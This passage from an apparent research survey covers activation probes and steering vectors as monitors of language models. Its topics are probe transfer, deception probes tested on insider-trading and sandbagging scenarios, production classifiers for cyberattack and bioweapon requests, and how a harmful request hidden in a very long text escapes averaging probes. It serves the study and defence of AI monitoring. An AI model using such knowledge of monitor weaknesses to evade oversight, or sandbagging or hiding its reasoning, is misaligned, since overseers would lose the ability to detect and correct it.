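Part of the problem is ordinary variance. Alpman and Altun split each training set in half and fitted a probe to each half. At γ = 0.3 the two probes pointed in very different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.2. At γ = 1 it was between 0.78 and 0.97.

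The directions in which activations vary most also matched across models much better than those in which they vary little, for all 30 pairs and all four tasks. Discriminant analysis puts extra weight on the low-variance directions, which are harder to estimate and less likely to mean the same thing in another model.

More training data did not help logistic regression catch up with the difference in means on any of the four tasks, so variance is not the whole explanation for the gap. Alpman and Altun had predicted before running the test that more data would help. On XSTest, the lead of the difference in means grew from 0.034 to 0.064. On TruthfulQA, with γ fixed at 0.1, more data raised AUROC on the old model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it on the new one from 0.72 to 0.62. The extra examples helped the probe use patterns that were real but specific to the old model.

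### The cost on familiar data

On three of the four tasks, the difference in means did at least as well as probes with less shrinkage, even on the model it was trained on. Small training sets probably explain much of this, because other researchers with more data found that using the difference in means reduced accuracy a lot.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift: Why Simple Probes Suffice*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to detect false or unsupported answers, using three datasets of about 4,000 to 20,000 examples. Logistic regression with a strong penalty did best on held-out parts of the same datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.920 for discriminant analysis with shrinkage and 0.834 for the difference in means.

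In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) varied the shrinkage as Alpman and Altun did, for truthfulness and for the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews. AUROC on held-out examples peaked at 0.96 to 0.98, near a setting equivalent to γ = 0.5, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 for the pure difference in means. When probes were transferred to other models, their advantage over guessing was 81% to 91% as large as that of probes trained on the new model. But Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes at the setting that detected best on the new model, so this result doesn't show which setting transfers best.

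### Flexible maps between models

Alpman and Altun also varied the map that translates between models. A rotation can only turn the activations, while ridge regression and neural networks can stretch, squeeze or bend them for a closer match. The table shows how much of the variation in one model's activations each map predicted on new sentences, and how well difference-in-means probes worked after translation, averaged over the four tasks.

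| Map | Variation predicted (20,000 sentences) | AUROC, 600 sentences | AUROC, 20,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation with one overall scale | 41% | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Rotation plus a neural network | 58% | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Ridge regression | 66% | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge regression (non-linear) | 66% | 0.856 | 0.875 |
| Neural network alone | 64% | 0.842 | 0.849 |

The flexible maps fitted better but transferred worse, even when using 33 times as many sentences, so a shortage of data is not the main cause. The maps learned to reproduce neutral text, and 97% of the variation in that text lay in a quarter of the directions. Fitting the other directions reduced the error only slightly, so ridge regression shrank the least variable quarter about seven times as much as the most variable quarter. But about 20% of the squared weight of a TruthfulQA probe, and 40% for MATH-500, lay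 outside the most variable quarter. The flexible maps therefore gave too little weight to low-variance directions. Discriminant analysis also transferred poorly, but because it gave those directions too much weight.

### Where logistic regression did better

Logistic regression did better than the difference in means in one test across datasets. Alpman and Altun trained probes to detect prompt injection on one public dataset, moved them to a new model, and tested them on another public dataset with different phrasing. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.835, against 0.781 for the difference in means.

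Logistic regression was also ahead, by 0.944 to 0.889, when the probes stayed on the model they were trained on, so the change of model does not explain its lead. But the test had only 116 prompts, and the result depended on how the researchers centered the activations. Logistic regression fell to 0.797 when they subtracted the average of the 600 sentences during training instead of the average of the training prompts. Choosing more varied sentences for the rotation, with code, dialogue and several languages, helped more than the choice of probe, raising logistic regression to 0.944 and the difference in means to 0.887.

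On XSTest, when probes were trained on the model they monitored, difference-in-means probes caught 86% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false alarm rate, and logistic regression caught 81%. That gap of about five percentage points is much smaller than the 30-point gap after a change of model. The strongest evidence for difference in means therefore comes from transfer between models, and a developer who keeps the same model has less reason to prefer it.

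Both methods did worse when the label described the model's own behavior. In one test, the probe had to predict whether the model would switch its answer to agree with the user. After transfer, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression and from 0.78 to 0.71 for the difference in means. On average, two models matched on whether they switched for only 78% of prompts, so even a perfect predictor of one model's behavior would often be wrong about another's.

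### Reusing a probe on a model's successors

Developers can sometimes reuse a probe without any map, because many new models start from the weights of an older one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained logistic regression probes on four base models with XSTest prompts, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One successor was the developer's chat model. The other was distilled, which here means it was trained further on reasoning written by a stronger model.

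The difference-in-means direction between safe and unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. The old probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest with the base models, and this changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 with the successors. A 30-degree turn should leave a probe with about 87% of the separation between the classes, since the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of that separation.

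Changing the dataset reduced performance far more than changing the model did. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, the same probes had AUROCs of only 0.67 to 0.84 on the base models. They flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts. At a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, they caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. Tsatsos tested transfer only for logistic regression probes, so the study does not compare how well different kinds of probe transfer.

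### Style, specialty and corpus

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated three of them. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, and had a language model rewrite each one in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. Logistic regression probes on four models learned to tell correct answers from wrong ones in the textbook style, with an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions. The average falls after each change were:

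| Change | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New writing style | 0.10 |
| New set of exam questions: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| New set of exam questions: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, the probes were barely better than guessing. Mishra and colleagues rewrote some of these questions in the MedQA format without changing the answers, and AUROC stayed at 0.56. After ruling out format, topic and style, they suspect the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers, but they did not test this directly.

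Mishra and colleagues also compared the two kinds of probe across writing styles. The difference in means lost 0.075 AUROC on average, and logistic regression lost 0.095. On clinical notes, the hardest style, the difference in means scored 0.07 higher than logistic regression. They suggest that the penalty in logistic regression ties the probe too closely to the textbook style. It seems more likely that the penalty is too weak, because a stronger one would move logistic regression toward the difference in means. Training logistic regression on a mix of all four styles raised its AUROC by 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles, about three times the gap between the two methods' average losses.

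### Truth and deception probes on new datasets

Most tests of truth and deception probes since 2025 show the same pattern, with excellent results on familiar data and uneven ones elsewhere. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), deception probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) instead tested a probe on three scenarios it had not seen, and compared it with probes trained on each scenario:

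| Scenario | Trained on other data | Trained on the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, reporting | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The probes trained on each scenario used only 100 directions of the activation space. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect the deception, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction.

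Truth probes trained on different tasks often point in different directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and that transfer worked only between aligned probes. Lee and colleagues found that difference-in-means directions also vary between datasets, with a cosine of only about 0.12. In a small pilot on one model, they applied the direction from prewritten true and false answers to answers the model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

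A low cosine can also be misleading. On MATH-500, Alpman and Altun's transferred probes had a cosine of only about 0.13 with probes trained on the new model, yet kept about 95% of their advantage over guessing. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a measure that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ × w_bᵀΣw_b)

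Here wₐ and w_b are the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the test data has a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests the probes disagree. The weighted cosine is 0.998, because the second axis hardly affects either score.

In Ying and colleagues' experiments, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Computing it still requires labels for the new dataset, because the second probe has to be trained on that dataset.

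The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to please the user. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie.

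Ying and colleagues also compared difference in means, logistic regression and discriminant analysis, and chose logistic regression for its results across the five kinds of truth. Each of their training sets had at least about 1,200 statements, several times as many as Alpman and Altun's, which may have helped logistic regression.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, including the two kinds of lie that the other probes had failed to detect. A single direction can therefore work for all these datasets, even though training on one dataset doesn't find it. But the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, so this doesn't show that it would detect a new kind.

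## When does a monitor need more than a linear probe?

A linear probe scores one activation at a time, but a language model computes an activation for every token, so a monitor has to combine many scores into one verdict on the text. Averaging the scores often works on short texts, but in a very long text it can hide a dangerous request almost completely. Fitting the probe's direction more carefully does little to fix this.

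### Detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on users' prompts to Gemini. The task is difficult because many legitimate requests resemble malicious ones. A student may ask how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and a programmer may want a model to look for vulnerabilities in their own code.

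The training set had 3,175 prompts, of which only 41 were multi-turn attacks, conversations that start harmlessly and turn malicious over several messages. It contained no long texts. The validation set, which the researchers used to choose each probe's threshold, had only short prompts. The three sets shared no prompts, and every test set differed in some way from the training and validation data:

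- The ordinary short prompts were all about coding, while those in the validation set were all about other things.
- The long texts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They consisted of public code with a request placed before it, after it or just before the last repository.
- Other test sets contained multi-turn conversations, harmless security questions and attacks in disguised wording.

Because attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts would affect far more people than there are attackers. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the error rates as

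test error = (50 × ordinary false alarms + 5 × missed attacks + 2 × security false alarms) / 57

where each term is the average rate over the test sets of that kind, and "security" means harmless questions about security.

### How a long text hides a short request

Suppose a probe gives ordinary tokens an average score of −1 and the tokens of a harmful request a score of 5. If the request is 100 tokens long and the whole text has n tokens, the average score is

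−1 + 6 × 100/n

In a text of 200 tokens the average is 2, well above the −1 of a harmless text. In a text of 900,000 tokens it is −0.9993. The averages of harmless texts differ from each other by much more than 0.0007, so no threshold can separate the harmful text from them.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, using a second learned direction to determine how much each token counts. Harmful tokens can still be diluted, but it takes a longer text. If they count 100 times as much as ordinary ones, they get 99% of the weight in the 200-token text, and the score is 4.9. In the long text, with its 899,900 ordinary tokens, they get only 1.1% of the weight, and the score falls to −0.93.

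Taking the maximum does prevent it, because the harmful text scores 5 at any length. But in a longer text, some ordinary token is more likely to score high by chance. If ordinary scores vary independently around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3, a harmless text of 200 tokens sets off a false alarm 0.6% of the time. A harmless text of 900,000 tokens almost always does, since about 28 of its tokens will exceed the threshold.

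A rolling-window probe averages the scores within every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. One stray high score can no longer trigger it, while a 100-token request still fills whole windows and scores about 5. The probe may miss a request much shorter than the window. For example, three harmful tokens among ten would bring the average to only 0.8. In practice, the scores of neighboring tokens are correlated, so averaging reduces false alarms less than it would if the scores were independent.

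Kramár and colleagues combined the last two ideas with attention. Their MultiMax probe has several heads, each with its own scoring direction, and adds up the highest token score from each. Their rolling attention probe takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Both probes first pass each activation through a small neural network with two layers of width 100. For activations of width 4,096, that network would have about 420,000 trained numbers, roughly a hundred times as many as a linear probe.

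### What the probes missed

These are the main results. "Linear, moving average" is a linear probe that keeps a running average, giving each new token half the weight, and takes the highest value that average reaches. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Kramár and colleagues used it to generate and test about 2,500 probe designs. The Gemini rows are language models instructed to classify the prompt.

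| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short | False alarms, ordinary long | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
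| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Linear, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.63% |

In this test, linear probes could not catch long attacks without raising far too many false alarms. The averaging linear probe missed 14% of short attacks, close to the attention probe's 10%, but it missed nearly all of the long ones. A linear probe that used a moving average instead caught 98% of the long attacks, but it also flagged 14% of the harmless long texts and 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

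Poorly chosen training settings may also have lowered the linear probes' scores here. Kramár and colleagues ran similar comparisons on public datasets without a distribution shift, and their linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for logistic regression. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Their attention probes still scored about 0.03 higher than logistic regression. Better training might therefore improve the linear results on short prompts, but it wouldn't remove the dilution in long ones.

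Whether probes beat language models depends on how much a missed attack matters. Flash has the lowest error in the table, but when Kramár and colleagues lowered the weight of missed attacks from 5 to 1 and reset the thresholds, the rolling attention probe's error was 0.88%, below Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. With those weights, the averaging linear probe missed every long attack and still beat Flash-Lite, so a developer who looks only at the combined score could easily overlook that failure.

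Deliberate evasion remains unsolved for probes and language-model classifiers alike.

### Structure or training data?

Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work well across many kinds of distribution shift. In their experiments, design made the larger difference. When the training data had no long texts, replacing the averaging linear probe with an attention probe cut the test error from 6.18% to 3.53%, and a design found by AlphaEvolve cut it to 2.53%. Adding long texts to the attention probe's training data cut its error from 3.53% to 2.38%.

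On long texts alone, the two remedies worked about equally well, but training with long texts raised the cost of training 22-fold because their activations don't fit in the training hardware's memory. AlphaEvolve had some advantage because the scores that guided its search included results on long texts. The rolling attention probe reached 2.64% without that search.

Kramár and colleagues measured the separate effect of adding long texts but of no other addition to the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much variety in that data matters in general. Results on multi-turn attacks suggest that it matters a good deal. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of these attacks, AlphaEvolve's design missed 32%, and Flash missed 14%. The rolling attention probe's training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks.

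Adding capacity without the right structure didn't help. Increasing the number of heads in the MultiMax probe from 10 to 20 raised false alarms on long texts from 8% to 82%. Each head takes a maximum over the whole text, so each extra head gives a harmless token another chance to score high. Results for this design also varied widely between training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

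### The same probe, trained 100 times

A neural network starts training from random weights, so training on the same examples can produce different probes. A developer can observe this variation directly. Kramár and colleagues trained every design from 100 random starting points, known as seeds, and kept the seed with the lowest validation error for each design. The table compares the test error of a typical seed, the seed they kept, and the seed that did best on the test data.

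| Probe | Typical seed | Best on validation data | Best on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| MultiMax | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Linear, average | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear, moving average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |

The averaging linear probe comes out nearly the same with every seed. Among the attention probes, one seed had half the error of the one chosen on validation data. That data couldn't be used to tell which seeds handled long texts or multi-turn conversations well, because it contained neither. The moving-average probe is also linear, but it does vary between seeds, probably because taking a maximum over a long text magnifies small differences in the probe's direction.

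Kramár and colleagues recommend trying several seeds but spending more effort on the probe's design. Choosing the seed by validation error lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the averaging linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points for typical seeds. When they resampled the seeds to check the ranking, the rolling attention probe beat both linear probes every time and the attention probe more than 99% of the time, but it had no significant lead over AlphaEvolve's design.

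### When the whole conversation matters

Maximum and rolling-window probes do worse when the evidence is spread over the whole text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The six test datasets came from other sources and included medical records, mental health posts and conversations in which a model uses software tools.

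Attention probes and plain averages were among the three best designs, with the attention probe slightly ahead of the average. With little training data, the average did best. Probes that took the maximum or the highest rolling average were less accurate on most of the datasets. McKenzie and colleagues explain that the stakes of a conversation often depend on context from all of its tokens, while a maximum responds to the single most alarming word. One word could also mislead their attention probe, which flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency".

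A developer who chooses between averaging a probe's scores and taking their maximum is making an assumption about where in the text the evidence lies, and either choice can be wrong. Before choosing, the developer can insert known examples into harmless texts of increasing length and check whether the probe still finds them.

### Probes against language-model classifiers

McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with two kinds of language-model monitor. They prompted the first kind to judge the conversation. For the second, they replaced the output layer with a classifier and fine-tuned all the weights on the same synthetic data they used to train the probes.

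On the shifted test data, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. They did better than a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B and the prompted versions of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, but worse than a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. The two fine-tuned models performed differently even though both had billions of trainable weights and were trained on the same data. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that they didn't tune the settings for Gemma well enough, and they also saw large differences between seeds. So training many weights didn't in itself ruin performance on new data, but it made the outcome harder to predict.

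The probes were weaker at low false alarm rates. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Neither is good enough to block users' requests on its own.

Training probes on examples from the setting where they will run can close the gap with prompted language models. Adding 32 labelled examples from the test sources to the synthetic training data improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so it is unclear whether probes or fine-tuned models benefit more from them.

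In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained monitors to detect requests about biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts. They tested the monitors on new kinds of disguised request and on prompts that outside testers had written to attack other classifiers. A linear probe that averaged over the text did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier in the comparison, a language model that takes 0.6% as much compute to run as the model being monitored. When the probe instead used the moving average described above, which they introduced to handle long inputs, it did better than a classifier that takes 2% as much compute but worse than one that takes 9%.

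They also tried a method between a probe and a full classifier. It reuses all but the last layer of the guarded model and retrains a copy of that layer to predict whether the prompt is harmful. This slightly outperformed a dedicated classifier that takes 25% as much compute to run as the guarded model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one was not clearly better.

However, these partly retrained models had a much higher loss on data like the training set than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the new prompts. Cunningham and colleagues think that the larger model's features helped them generalize. A developer who compared the classifiers only on familiar data would have rejected the retrained layer, even though it did as well on new prompts and took far less compute to run.

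### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Probes need very little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations they use. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. A developer can therefore run a probe on every prompt and use a language-model monitor only when the probe's score is inconclusive, an arrangement called a cascade.

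Kramár and colleagues tested a version in which the probe has two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if its score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends everything in between to a language model. To set the thresholds, they start by sending every validation prompt to the language model. They then move prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, each time choosing the ones that add the least error per call saved. Some steps lower the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

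A cascade of the rolling attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues report the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error estimates have wide, overlapping margins, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler cascade with one threshold, in which the first stage clears the prompts that look safe and the second stage judges the rest. Its cost per harmless prompt is

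cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. Suppose the second stage is as large as the guarded model and costs 1 cent per prompt. Checking a million prompts with it would cost $10,000. By the illustrative figures of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe costs 0.1% as much, or $10 for the million. If it passes on 5% of the prompts, the second stage costs $500 and the total is $510.

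Using a retrained layer as the first stage, at 4.25% of the full cost, would bring the total to $925. On a budget of $500, the probe could send 4.9% of prompts to the second stage, but the retrained layer could send only 0.75%. This is why the probe made the better first stage in their tests when the budget was below 5% of the full cost, although the retrained layer was generally better. Both cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

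How much compute a two-stage monitor saves depends on how well the first stage separates the easy cases from the hard ones. McKenzie and colleagues sent the prompts closest to the median probe score to a language model. When that model was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, sending 40% of prompts was as accurate as sending all of them. Half of the conversations in their test data were high-stakes, so the median score lay near the boundary between the classes. In real traffic, where dangerous prompts are rare, the median prompt is plainly harmless, and a developer would have to choose a much higher range of scores to send to the second stage.

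A cascade also misses any attack that its first stage misses, because prompts cleared by the probe are never passed to the language model. If the probe averages across a million tokens and clears a long attack, a better second stage cannot catch it.

Anthropic has since built a cascade for production use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and escalate suspicious exchanges, and linear probes work together with separate classifiers. The system needs a fortieth of the computation of the baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the probes.

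### How far can developers rely on reading activations?

Any classifier that reads the prompt can see a request for help with a cyberattack, but a model's own intentions may not appear in its text at all. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports growing concern at Anthropic that monitors that read only outputs and written reasoning will become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to develop monitors that read activations.

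A linear probe can detect only what its developer has thought to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents an alternative, which trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A probe would have needed labelled examples of that belief, and this method did not. But it trains two entire language models, so it has far more capacity than a linear probe, and the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions.

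Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text. In December 2026, Lindsey judged that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

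## How reliably do steering vectors work on new inputs?

Steering vectors usually shift a model's average behavior in the intended direction, even on data that differs somewhat from the examples used to build them. They are much less reliable on individual inputs. In multiple-choice tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, steering shifted the model's behavior in the wrong direction on about a third of inputs.

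### Contrastive activation addition

Most of the evidence concerns contrastive activation addition (CAA), a recipe that Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023 and that Braun used for the impatience vector described earlier. Tan and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Collect several hundred multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. For example, a question might ask whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better in secret, with the choices "(A) No" and "(B) Yes".
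2. Randomize which letter goes with the behavior, so that the vector doesn't simply encode "B rather than A".
3. Average the difference between the activations at the two answer letters over all the questions.
4. Test different layers and strengths on held-out questions and keep the best.
5. Add the vector, multiplied by the strength, at that layer while the model generates its answer.

Here is an invented example with four questions and activations of only two numbers:

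| Question | With the behavior | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| 4 | (1, 2) | (1, 5) | (0, −3) |

The average difference, (2, 0), is the steering vector. At a strength of 1.5, the developer adds (3, 0), so an activation of (1, 4) becomes (4, 4). At −1.5, the same activation becomes (−2, 4). The developer adds the same amount for question 4 as for the others, although question 4's own difference is at right angles to the vector.

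Tan and colleagues tried steering at every layer and chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They repeated the search on the datasets where steering worked worst and nearly always found the same best layer, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failures.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Earlier evaluations mostly reported a vector's average effect on the kind of data used to create it. Tan and colleagues also measured its effect on each input. For every question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the difference between the scores for the two answers at each strength. They fitted a line to these seven differences and called its slope "steerability". If the difference rises steadily from −3 to 3, for example, steerability is 2. A negative slope means that increasing the strength makes the behavior less likely.

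Steerability varied widely within all 40 datasets, and each included some questions with negative slopes. In a dataset about accepting a neutral change of goals, most questions had slopes near a high median. In a dataset about preferring short-term rewards, the slopes formed two clusters. In some datasets with two clusters, the slopes in one cluster were negative.

Answer position explains part of the spread. The vector worked better in the goal-change dataset when B was the answer showing the behavior, but in a dataset about self-awareness it worked better when that answer was A. The training questions were already balanced between the two letters, so balancing them can't solve the problem. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter doesn't help either, because the correction changes the model's answers but not how much the vector shifts them. The letter and the choice between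 "Yes" and "No" accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts would make steering vectors more reliable. They used 36 datasets and seven kinds of prompt, some of which added an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, or five worked examples. All seven worked on average, and none was clearly best. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of inputs depending on the kind of prompt, and on 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

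Braun concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents a behavior, and that better training data probably can't fix it. The results for whole datasets support this, because behaviors that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others. The results for individual questions fit less well, because the effects of different vectors on the same questions often correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively. One vector may therefore work on a question where another fails.

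### Predicting whether a vector will work

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how well steering works. One is agreement, the average cosine similarity between each question's activation difference and the final steering vector. In the invented example, the cosines are 0.95, 0.95, 0.55 and 0, for an average of 0.61. On datasets with higher agreement, steering had a larger average effect and moved fewer inputs in the wrong direction.

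Differences that point in different directions also partly cancel, which makes the vector shorter. In the example, the differences have an average length of 3.2, which is 1.6 times the vector's length of 2. Braun found that this ratio was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If the differences are all about equally long, the ratio is one divided by the average cosine, so ratios of 2 and 4 correspond to average cosines of 0.5 and 0.25.

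The other predictor is how well the vector's direction separates activations with the behavior from activations without it. Braun divides the distance between the two groups' averages by the typical standard deviation within a group. If the averages are at 1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the result is 4, and about 2% of normally distributed activations fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, the result is 1, and 31% fall on the wrong side. A developer can calculate both predictors from the activations that produced the vector, before steering the model.

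Braun also found that the classes separated completely along directions from logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, even in datasets that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents the hard-to-steer behaviors clearly along some other direction, because Braun fitted each direction to 1,000 activations of width 4,096 and measured separation on the same activations. A linear classifier can almost always perfectly separate so few points in that many dimensions, even with random labels.

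The evidence for both predictors is correlational and comes from one model and multiple-choice questions. Braun suspects that agreement and separation both depend on whether the model represents the behavior along one consistent direction.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a different check for concepts that a model can express in one token. Billa takes the step that turns a model's final activation into token scores, applies it to activations from earlier layers, and counts how often the correct token gets the highest score. Billa then compared each concept's best result from any layer with its largest steering effect. Across 24 concepts, the rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

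For continents, the correct token came first on up to 70% of prompts, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the correct token came first on fewer than 5% of prompts, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. Checking how often the correct token comes first requires no training, and developers can do it on a small model first. Results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B with a rank correlation of 0.85.

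Billa's results are also evidence against the common practice of steering at the middle layer. Steering there worked for refusal in a small Llama model, but steering facts in Gemma 2 2B had an effect only at late layers, such as layer 22 of 26.

The high correlations held only for closely matched concepts, each with two classes of answer and the same style of prompt. Across a more mixed set of tasks, such as arithmetic and analogies, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The check also predicts only the average effect on a concept, so it can't identify which inputs will show the opposite of the intended effect.

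### Why is such a simple method so variable?

A steering vector has few free values, so by the bias-variance argument it should vary little between training samples. A new sample of training questions does usually produce nearly the same vector. But the effect of that vector can still vary a great deal between inputs.

To separate the two kinds of variation, let Δ(x) be the difference between the two activations for question x. Let s be the average difference over all possible questions, and ŝ the average over n training questions. Suppose that Δ(x) is exactly the change that question x needs. The average squared error on new questions is then

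average of |Δ(x) − s|² + average of |ŝ − s|²

The first term is squared bias, because the method adds s on average over many training samples, but the vector needed for question x is Δ(x). The second term is variance. If the first term equals V, the second equals V/n, because ŝ is an average of n independent differences. With 250 training questions, the bias term is 250 times the variance term, and collecting more questions reduces only the variance.

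This exaggerates the bias somewhat, since parts of each difference may not affect behavior. But it explains how a method with few free parameters can give uneven results. A steering vector applies the same change to every input, so when inputs need different changes, the errors vary from input to input. Statisticians count these errors as bias.

The same reasoning shows how quickly a vector settles down. If the training differences are M times as long as the average difference s, the cosine between ŝ and s is about

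1/√(1 + (M² − 1)/n)

For Braun's most and least steerable datasets, with ratios of about 2 and 4, this gives:

| Training questions | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
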